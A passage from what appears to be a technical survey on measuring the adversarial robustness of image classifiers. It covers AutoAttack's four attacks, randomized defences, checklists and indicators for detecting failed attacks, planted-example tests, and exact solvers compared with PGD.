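| APGD, cross-entropy | raises the loss within the budget | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | raises one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the nearest boundary with one class | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 tries | 5,000 |

Melamed and colleagues give the total as 9,727. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it moves the model's output scores toward a misclassification.

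The next table shows how each attack did alone on five networks from Croce and Hein's tests.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
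| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the Atzmon network, cross-entropy fails because its gradient rounds to zero. FAB avoids this problem because it uses the gap between two logits divided by the size of that gap's gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales both parts equally, so the ratio stays the same. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* proves that rescaling the logits doesn't affect FAB's output. FAB also has no step size that an evaluator could set badly.

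FAB still needs gradients that describe the boundary, and the k-winners-take-all network doesn't provide them because its output jumps when the input changes slightly. FAB broke none of the images on that network, so the 79.28% it reports is just the accuracy on unaltered images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest of the four attacks there. On the TRADES network, where gradients are informative, ignoring them is a disadvantage, and Square Attack finishes 6 points behind targeted APGD.

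FAB and targeted APGD left the bilateral network with almost the same accuracy but succeeded on partly different images. Worst-case accuracy is 2.17 points below accuracy under FAB alone, so the other attacks succeeded on 217 images where FAB had failed.

### Strongest attack or all four?

Carlini and colleagues remark that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to the worst-case accuracy. Croce and Hein's results support this. On 33 of their 49 models without random components, the worst-case accuracy was at most 0.1 points below the accuracy under the best single attack. The gap exceeded one point on only five models, all with gradients that hinder ordinary attacks.

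The evaluator doesn't know in advance which attack will be strongest. Targeted APGD was usually strongest on the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, and Square Attack on MNIST. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack could fall behind the best of the four on a single model. Targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 (89 on a network in the paper's appendix), and APGD on cross-entropy up to 89. Using all four attacks is valuable mostly because it protects the evaluator from relying on one that happens to fail.

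The same tests covered over 50 models from 35 defence papers, including nine randomized models. AutoAttack was not tuned to any defence, yet it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for every model but one. The exception was the network that Qin and colleagues trained to behave linearly and evaluated with 180 restarts of 200 steps, where AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published one. Among the 49 models without random components, targeted APGD alone gave a lower accuracy than the published figure on 45, FAB on 39, APGD with cross-entropy loss on 21 and Square Attack on 17. The original evaluations therefore often missed adversarial examples that a single standard attack could find.

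A collection of attacks can still overestimate robustness if all of them are weak against a particular model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that giving Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy on the k-winners-take-all network from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence that uses averaged gradients, and it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. AutoAttack's figure was far lower than the 52.4% in the original paper, but it was still a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

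AutoAttack remains in wide use. The RobustBench leaderboard relies on it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls that leaderboard the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack's four attacks on 1,024 validation images per model.

### Attacking only the survivors

An evaluator can drop broken images between attacks as well as between restarts. As Croce and colleagues describe, AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. It starts with the attack that takes the least compute.

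The sequence saves more queries when the model is less robust. The TRADES network correctly classifies 8,492 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. It still classifies 5,528 correctly after APGD on cross-entropy and about 5,310 after targeted APGD, so FAB and Square Attack, which use most of the queries, run on only those images instead of all 8,492. If every run used all its steps, the sequence would take about 53 million queries, compared with 83 million for running every attack on every correctly classified image. On the network by Pang and colleagues that scored 89% under cross-entropy and zero under targeted DLR, the sequence would end after the second attack and save about 80% of the queries.

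If attacks run independently and the code keeps every success, their order doesn't affect the final figure, but it does affect how useful each attack seems. In the five-input example, if attack A goes first, B breaks only one of the three survivors and looks weaker than A. The reverse happens if B goes first. The log of a sequential run records only what each attack added to the earlier ones, so an evaluator has to run an attack on all the inputs to measure its strength alone.

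### Attacks that add almost nothing

The gain from adding an attack is the share of inputs that only it breaks. If two attacks search in similar ways, this share can be close to zero however much computation they use. Gowal and colleagues combined tuned PGD, a multi-targeted attack, and a third attack that switches between the margin loss and the separate targets from one restart to the next.

| Network | PGD | Multi-targeted | Switching | Worst case |
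|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |

Combining all three attacks fooled the first network on no more images than the best single attack did, the second network on two more, and the third on three more. The three attacks used up to 560,000 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image, or more than a million queries. AutoAttack used fewer than 10,000 queries per image and left the TRADES network classifying 53.08% of images correctly, only three images more than the three attacks combined.

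Adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack also lowered measured accuracy only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points for the three networks that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in 2021. A large drop would have been surprising because AutoAttack already attacks each wrong class separately on CIFAR-10.

Such small gains are reassuring only if the attacks could have failed for different reasons. Suppose one attack misses 30% of the inputs on which the model can fail. A second attack with the same miss rate but independent misses would reduce the undetected share to 9%. A near-copy of the first would leave it at about 30%, even though the evaluation would now list two attacks that agree. Carlini and colleagues give PGD and the Basic Iterative Method as an example of similar attacks, since they differ in little more than PGD's random start. They recommend a short table of diverse attacks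 adapted to the defence over a long table of similar ones.

The seven cross-entropy attacks that all gave 78.94% for the Atzmon network were near-copies in this sense. For the same network, the worst case over AutoAttack's four attacks was 40.22%.

### Several threat models at once

The rule also covers an attacker who may choose between different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider several permitted sets S₁, …, S_n, such as a max-norm budget and a limit on the sum of absolute pixel changes. They define two error rates:

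worst-case error = share of inputs that fail somewhere in S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_n

average error = mean over j of the share of inputs that fail somewhere in S_j

They consider the worst-case rate more natural for security than the average, since a real attacker would use whichever change works. The average shows how a training method trades one kind of robustness against another.

Average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained against max-norm changes kept 71.0% accuracy under a max-norm attack with ε = 4/255, but only 16.4% under a limit on the sum of changes. The average of these is 43.7% (the paper prints 44.9%), while the worst case is 16.4%. An MNIST network trained against the sum of changes scored 78.5% under that limit, 50.6% under a Euclidean limit and zero under a max-norm limit. Its average accuracy was 43.0%, although an attacker free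 to choose among the three could fool it on every image. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the more damaging of two attacks for each image did much better, with 64.1% accuracy on average and 61.1% in the worst case.

The evaluator still needs several attacks for each permitted set. Tramèr and Boneh ran three attacks on an MNIST network trained against all three norms, limiting the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Two gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 66.3% and 62.4%, and an attack that uses only the predicted class reduced it to 68.6%. When an input counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all three attacks, accuracy was 53.9%. That is 8.5 points lower than under the strongest single attack, a much larger drop than combining AutoAttack's components usually gives.

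Tramèr and Boneh trace this to filters in the first layer that ignore a pixel until its value exceeds about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so the gradient through these filters starts at zero. An attacker with a limit on the sum of changes can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient doesn't show which ones to choose. An attack that tries changes and checks their effect on the prediction can find them.

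Taking the worst case also carries over errors from the individual attacks. If one attack returns images outside the permitted set, its false successes can push the measured robust accuracy below the true value, so that it is no longer an upper bound. Minimum-norm attacks can return such images because they have no fixed budget. Tramèr and Boneh discarded any result from these attacks that exceeded the limit.

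Even a correctly computed worst case over several perturbation sets doesn't cover attacks that combine perturbations from different sets. For example, an attacker could use half of the allowed rotation and half of the max-norm budget on the same image, and the resulting image may lie in neither set.

| Dataset and changes | Either kind | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-norm and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
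| CIFAR-10, max-norm and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm and sum of changes | 61.1% | 58.0% |

For a linear classifier with two classes, mixing two norm budgets can't help the attacker. If one change alters the margin by m₁ and the other by m₂, a mixture with weights β and 1 − β alters it by βm₁ + (1 − β)m₂, which never exceeds the larger of the two. This argument doesn't extend to rotations, because rotating an image doesn't add a fixed amount to each pixel. Tramèr and Boneh interpret the last row as consistent with the linear result. The 3.1-point drop is small, but it means the mixed attack fooled the network on about 31 more of the 1,000 test images. Either the network isn't quite linear or the mixed attack searched more thoroughly.

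### Models with random outputs

All of this assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Some defences add random noise or random transformations, and the worst-case rule then measures something else. Repeated tries add up in the same way as random restarts. If a model gets an image wrong on 5% of independent tries, then after 20 tries

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

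If every test image were like this, accuracy would be 95% after one try and 36% after 20, though nobody had improved the attack.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They tested randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and compared fresh noise at every try with noise that stayed fixed. Accuracy with fresh noise fell as the number of tries grew, while accuracy with fixed noise stayed level. Voting over many copies makes the answer much less variable, but the difference remained with the original defence's 100 copies per answer.

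The right figure depends on the threat model. If attackers can resubmit an image freely, as they often can with an online filter, the lower figure describes a real weakness. If they get only one attempt, the worst-case rule counts chance errors as successful attacks, so the figure it gives can fall below the model's true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues exclude randomized models from RobustBench partly because robust accuracy is defined differently for them.

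An evaluator can make this mistake unintentionally. A 100-step attack that stops at the first error gives the model up to 100 chances to misclassify each image. With a 1% chance of error per try, the attack would "succeed" on 63% of images even if it made no progress. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100, with a low of 21.9%. The paper's worst-case estimate after 100 steps, which appears to count an image as broken after any error, was 14.1%.

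Croce and Hein changed their procedure for randomized models. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and 20 outputs at each Square Attack step, and left out FAB because its results lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. For each image, they classified every attack's output five times, chose the output that the model got wrong most often, and reported the average accuracy on the chosen outputs. On a randomized ensemble, this accuracy was 45.56%, compared with 48.81% for the best single attack. The final measurement should use new random draws, since choosing based on five tries favours outputs that the model happened to get wrong in those tries.

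*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) likewise separates the search for adversarial examples from the final measurement. When it retested images from an earlier attack on randomized defences, robust accuracy was substantially higher than in the attack's original results. For one defence, retesting took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

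Randomness can also inflate measured accuracy by disrupting the attack's search. Lucas and colleagues used APGD to attack DiffPure, another defence based on a diffusion model, and measured 88% accuracy. When they fixed the noise, accuracy fell to 67%. They conclude that most of the defence's robustness comes from the cleaning step, but the gap could also arise because changing noise disrupted the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83% for defences of this kind and says the proper treatment of randomness is debated.

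## Tests that reveal a failed attack

A high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack failed. An attack that works can't produce certain results, so any one of them shows that the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist a year later.

### Results that a working attack can't produce

Several of the checks rest on the fact that an attacker with more options can't do worse. Every perturbation allowed at a small budget ε is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, reports such a rise for APGD on one of its networks and attributes the gradient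 problems to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach zero. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model assigns that grey image to a single class, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can substitute any image. An attack that leaves accuracy above these limits has failed, whatever the defence.

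Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, because an iterative attack could start with the same single step and then refine the result. If the iterative attack does worse, it may be stuck at a local maximum, or its steps may be too short, as they were against the network-traffic classifier discussed earlier. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single input. If most steps make no progress, a smaller step size may help.

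Gradient-based attacks should also beat gradient-free ones. An attacker who has the whole model can always ignore its gradients, so access to them can't hurt. But a particular gradient-based attack can still lose if the model's gradients are useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a win for the gradient-free attack as strong evidence of gradient masking, and they recommend comparing the attacks image by image.

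This check can also flag a model that is robust. On the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was lower under Square Attack than under APGD. The check correctly showed that APGD had missed some adversarial examples, but this didn't mean that the defence was broken.

Random sampling is an even weaker attack, so it should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points around each of about a hundred images.

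Doubling the number of iterations should barely change the measured accuracy. If accuracy falls, the original run was too short, but even if it holds steady, the attack may have stalled, as PGD did on the TRADES network. Carlini and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255, attacks with a step size of one brightness level generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although a few cases have needed a million.

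### Defences that pass

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of masked gradients might not cover every case. Researchers still began to cite the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence didn't rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defence, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, and its original evaluation showed none of the five signs.

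Popovic and colleagues attacked the defence with ordinary PGD and then with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several draws of the noise at each step. The networks below classify images into 100 ImageNet classes, and the attacks use ε = 4/255.

| Noise in the weights | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with EoT, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
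| One level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One level per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add 9 to 12 points of robustness. When the attack averages over the noise, the noisy networks are 3 to 8 points less robust than the network without noise. The five signs probably didn't reveal this because noise weakens every kind of attack without changing which attacks are strongest.

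Carlini and colleagues also note that the models on which gradient-free attacks fail are most often randomized. This weakens an argument in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the 2026 paper on a defence with random components. The defence kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models. The paper cites this as the expected order when gradients are informative, but Square Attack might well have been the weaker attack even if the gradients had been poor. The paper also presents as a good sign that accuracy under PGD kept falling as the number of iterations rose. By the doubling check, a continuing fall suggests that the attack had not converged. The paper does acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the figure further.

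### Six indicators from inside the attack

These checks all compare the final results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead monitor a single attack as it runs, using six indicators of failure, each paired with a fix.

| Indicator | Fires on an image if | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | approximate the faulty component's derivative |
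| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | average over random draws (EoT) |
| Silent success | the last point fails but an earlier one succeeded | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | the last ten steps brought 1% or more of the total progress | take larger steps or more of them |
| Transfer failure | the result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | use a closer stand-in or another loss |
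| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a budget | change the loss |

The evaluator computes the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, because a single positive result means that the gradients need repair. The next three indicators need a completed run. If the attack still fails and none of these five indicators is positive, the evaluator removes the budget and checks the last indicator on ten images.

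When a component of the model makes gradients unavailable, an attack can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The attack runs the real model forwards but replaces that component with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. If the component rounds pixel values, the replacement can be the identity function, because the rounded image is close to the original.

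For unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss L₀ at the image and L₁, …, L_s at s = 100 random points within a distance of 0.001:

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ |L₀ − L_i| / |L₀| , 1 )

If L₀ is 2.0 and two neighbours have losses of 1.5 and 2.4, their relative changes are 25% and 20%, both above the 10% threshold. V averaged 0.41 for k-winners-take-all, 1.00 for a defence that randomly transforms images, and about 0.03 or less for the other seven models. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have flagged the same two defences.

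Transfer failure matters when an attack can't use the real model directly. One evaluation of JPEG compression, for example, attacked a copy of the network without the compression step. Many of the resulting images fooled the copy but not the defended network, so its high accuracy was weak evidence that the defence worked.

### Measuring late progress

Pintor and colleagues write the attack as a minimization, so a lower loss is better for the attacker. If L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the lowest loss up to step i of an n-step run, the incomplete-optimization indicator uses

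D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (max L̂ − min L̂), with k = 10

and fires if D is at least 1%. The table shows two invented runs of 50 steps. For simplicity, each new lowest loss falls on one of the steps shown.

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, loss | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Run A, lowest so far | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Run B, loss | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
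| Run B, lowest so far | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In run A, D = (1.3 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 10%, so the indicator fires. In run B, D is zero, although the loss itself is still changing. The lowest loss so far falls by a total of 3.0 in both runs, so an improvement of just 0.03 in the last ten steps would trigger the indicator.

Because k is fixed, D depends on the length of the run. An attack that makes equal progress at every step has D = 10/n, which is 20% for 50 steps but only 0.5% for 2,000. The indicator would not flag the longer run, even though the attack was still improving. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% if the attack makes any progress. This is why D averaged exactly 100% in the ten-step evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence. An attack with zero gradients never improves its loss, so its D is zero, which looks like convergence.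 This happened with defensive distillation, where only the first and last indicators detected the failure.

Another measure of convergence, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), does not depend on run length. It estimates how much more an attack could gain within the budget if the gradient at its final point held everywhere. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracked FOSC during training. In unstable training runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fluctuated only slightly, but FOSC changed sharply within the same epoch (one pass through the training data). Networks with overestimated accuracy also tended to have jagged loss surfaces. Gradient masking can therefore appear by accident in a standard training method, and an evaluator who watches only accuracy may miss it.

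### Successes that the software threw away

A PGD run can find an adversarial example and then step past it, so a program that returns only the last point may count the image as robust. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. An evaluator can fix it without editing the library by wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point so far.

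AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless in a direct attack, but an evaluator who tests the output on a second model loses the altered images that failed against the first model but might have fooled the second.

The error matters most when the loss surface is jagged. Among the image defences that Pintor and colleagues tested, silent successes appeared only with k-winners-take-all and the random transformations, the two with unstable predictions. They also appeared on 12% of the programs used to test a Windows malware detector. On a smooth loss surface, the last point is usually close to the best one, so the error probably had little effect on published results for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

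Later work found further differences between libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarizes tests of 102 attacks with AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, which scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of any attack. One attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Some implementations crashed under certain conditions or indexed the labels incorrectly. An evaluation should therefore state the library and version of each attack, because readers can't judge an attack's strength from its name alone.

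### Two repaired evaluations

In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, the model kept 67% accuracy on 100 images after 50 steps of PGD. Predictions were unstable on all ten images in the preliminary test, and 23% of the images were silent successes, where the attack found an adversarial example but returned a point that wasn't one. Keeping those successes would have lowered accuracy to about 44% with no extra steps. Pintor and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around the image at each step and increased the number of steps, which lowered accuracy to 9%.

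After these repairs, late progress still triggered an alarm on 6% of the images, and the attack without a budget still failed on two out of ten. Both alarms suggested that a stronger attack was possible, and Tramèr and colleagues had already built one. Their averaged-gradient attack, described earlier, also reduced a normally trained version of the network to 0% accuracy.

The other defence applies random affine transformations, such as small rotations and shifts, to each image before classification. Its original evaluation used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so the attack couldn't quite reach the edge of the permitted set even from the original image. Accuracy under this attack was 32%. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 200 draws of the random transformation, kept the best point and ran more steps, which lowered accuracy to 0%. The standard APGD attacks, which don't average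 over the randomness, lowered it only to 12%.

The silent-success indicator is harder to interpret here. It fired on 33% of the images, one percentage point more than the 32% that survived, probably because some of these successes were chance errors, which any randomized model makes.

### Alarms on six robust models

Pintor and colleagues also applied APGD to six published robust models, five of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. The unconstrained-attack indicator flagged a failure on all six. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on all ten test images for one model and on two to five of the ten for each of the others. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

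This claim is too strong if it means that the reported accuracies are far from the truth. The alarm shows that the attack got stuck on some images, since a misclassified input certainly exists when the perturbation size is unlimited. It doesn't show that one exists within 8/255. A single failure among ten images is enough to flag a model, and the indicator doesn't estimate how many points of accuracy a better attack would remove. For the networks that led RobustBench in 2021, as described earlier, adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack barely changed the results.

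The choice of attack may explain part of the result. Pintor and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network as a control, and no indicator fired. But they attacked the control using PGD with a fixed step size of 0.03, and the other six models using APGD. Running both attacks on all seven models would show whether the alarms come from the models or from APGD. An evaluator who sees this alarm should attack the same images within the original budget, using another loss or a gradient-free search, and report how many more the model misclassifies.

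Even if no indicator fires, the model may be less robust than it looks, as Pintor and colleagues stress. In their tests of seven defences, at least one indicator fired whenever an attack greatly overestimated robustness. However, they chose most of the seven because those defences' evaluations were known to be wrong, and they set the two numerical thresholds on the same models. The 1,000-step PGD attack on the TRADES network would probably have triggered no indicator, since its gradients were usable and its loss had levelled off, but its result was still 3.5 points too high.

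AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomized model. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), the researchers describe this warning as easy to miss. They had applied the standard version of AutoAttack to a randomized ensemble without realizing that it could fail there.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then check whether the original attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

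1. Sample many random points inside the permitted set, usually 999, and one point at a corner of the set, where every pixel has moved by the full ε.
2. Run all of these points and the original image through the defended network without its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, which must assign the corner point to class 1 and all the other points to class 0. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
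4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

The corner point is a valid adversarial example, so an attack that finds no misclassification has failed. The test replaces only the last layer, so any gradient masking in the earlier layers still affects the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer to match the original range of logits, because very large or small logits can by themselves make an attack fail. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

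Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed. Earlier researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but the attack used to evaluate it found only 4% of the planted examples. The evaluation code had left the network's normalization layers in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. With those layers frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

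The other newly broken defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. For such defences, the planted point must also get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack must find a point that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

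Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the altered classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy. Random guessing found a misclassification on more than 75% of the images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of interior points to 9,999.

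They therefore always compare the attack with random guessing and adjust the test's difficulty, mainly by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example. On one defence, two weak attacks that had reduced robust accuracy to 32.32% and 8.16% found fewer planted examples as the test became harder. The FAB attack, which had reduced it to 0.71%, still found all of them. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. Because an evaluator can ease the test enough for a weak attack to pass, a score is hard to interpret without the success rate of random guessing.

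A useful attack can fail a test that is too hard. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 95%, although each had considerably lowered the accuracy of the defence it targeted. An attack that fails the test may be missing adversarial examples, but the ones it has found are still valid.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the test on a newer defence that combines predictions from several layers and noisy image resolutions. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images, but the original evaluation code found only 60% of the planted examples. They also plotted the loss around an image and saw sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the defence's randomness. They then replaced the step that combines the layers' predictions with a simple average, attacked that version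 and used the resulting images against the full defence, which lowered its accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it to 11.3%.

Their first version of this attack exceeded the allowed budget. It ran in several stages and measured the budget in each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages a pixel could have moved by k · 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. None of the tests for weak attacks would have caught it, because an attack that exceeds its budget passes them more easily. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one evaluates them against the original defence and data.

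## How far attacks fall short of the best possible attack

An attack can miss adversarial examples without triggering any warning. On small networks, an evaluator can count the misses by comparing the attack's results with those of a solver, which finds the true smallest perturbation or proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. On larger networks, the closest substitute for a solver is the best result from a large pool of attacks.

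### How a solver settles an image

Many networks consist of linear steps and ReLU units, which output max(v, 0) for an input v. If the on/off state of every unit were fixed, the whole network would be linear and a solver could easily find the worst permitted image. The problem is hard because there are so many on/off combinations.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unit a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If v lies between l and u, the unit's output y satisfies

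y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

The second and fourth conditions force y = v when a = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when a = 0. The solver also requires the input to lie in the permitted set S(x) and some wrong class to have a higher logit than the true one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, S(x) contains no adversarial examples.

A ReLU needs no switch if its input can't change sign within the budget. One MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 could change state, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In an adversarially trained network of the same shape, 546 could change state, and the solver took 136 seconds.

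### The gap in distance

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack with the true minimum distances. The comparison used two MNIST networks with fewer than 100 hidden units each, ten images, and all nine wrong classes as targets. Starting from the attack's result, a solver found the minimum distance to within 0.001.

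| Network and norm | Cases settled | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained, max-norm | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, max-norm | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Normally trained, sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

They disregard the third row because the solver finished so few cases. The first row may be unrepresentative too. The solver evidently finished more often when the adversarial example was close to the original input, since the attack's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases but only 0.042 over those it finished.

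The average gap was only 12%, which the paper takes as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks come close to the best possible attack. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse local minimum. A small first step towards the true minimum fixed this, but random first steps didn't help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others, so trying every target doesn't necessarily correct the error.

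If an attack always found perturbations 10% larger than the smallest that would work, then at a fixed budget ε it would miss every image whose smallest successful perturbation is between about 0.91ε and ε.

The attack's comparison of the two networks was more accurate than the distances it found. On the 35 max-norm cases that the solver settled for both networks, adversarial training raised the attack's mean distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the mean true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, both by a factor of a little over four. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the true minimum was smaller on the adversarially trained network.

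### The gap at a fixed budget

Tjeng and colleagues compared accuracy under PGD with exact robust accuracy on several MNIST networks. The convolutional networks below were each trained for the budget shown, using a method that makes robustness easier to prove. The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

| Network | ε | PGD | Exact | Breakable images that PGD missed |
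|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example was only just inside the budget. For these images, the misclassified region within S(x) is usually small, and few starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network trained to push its adversarial examples to a distance just under ε would look robust to PGD without being robust.

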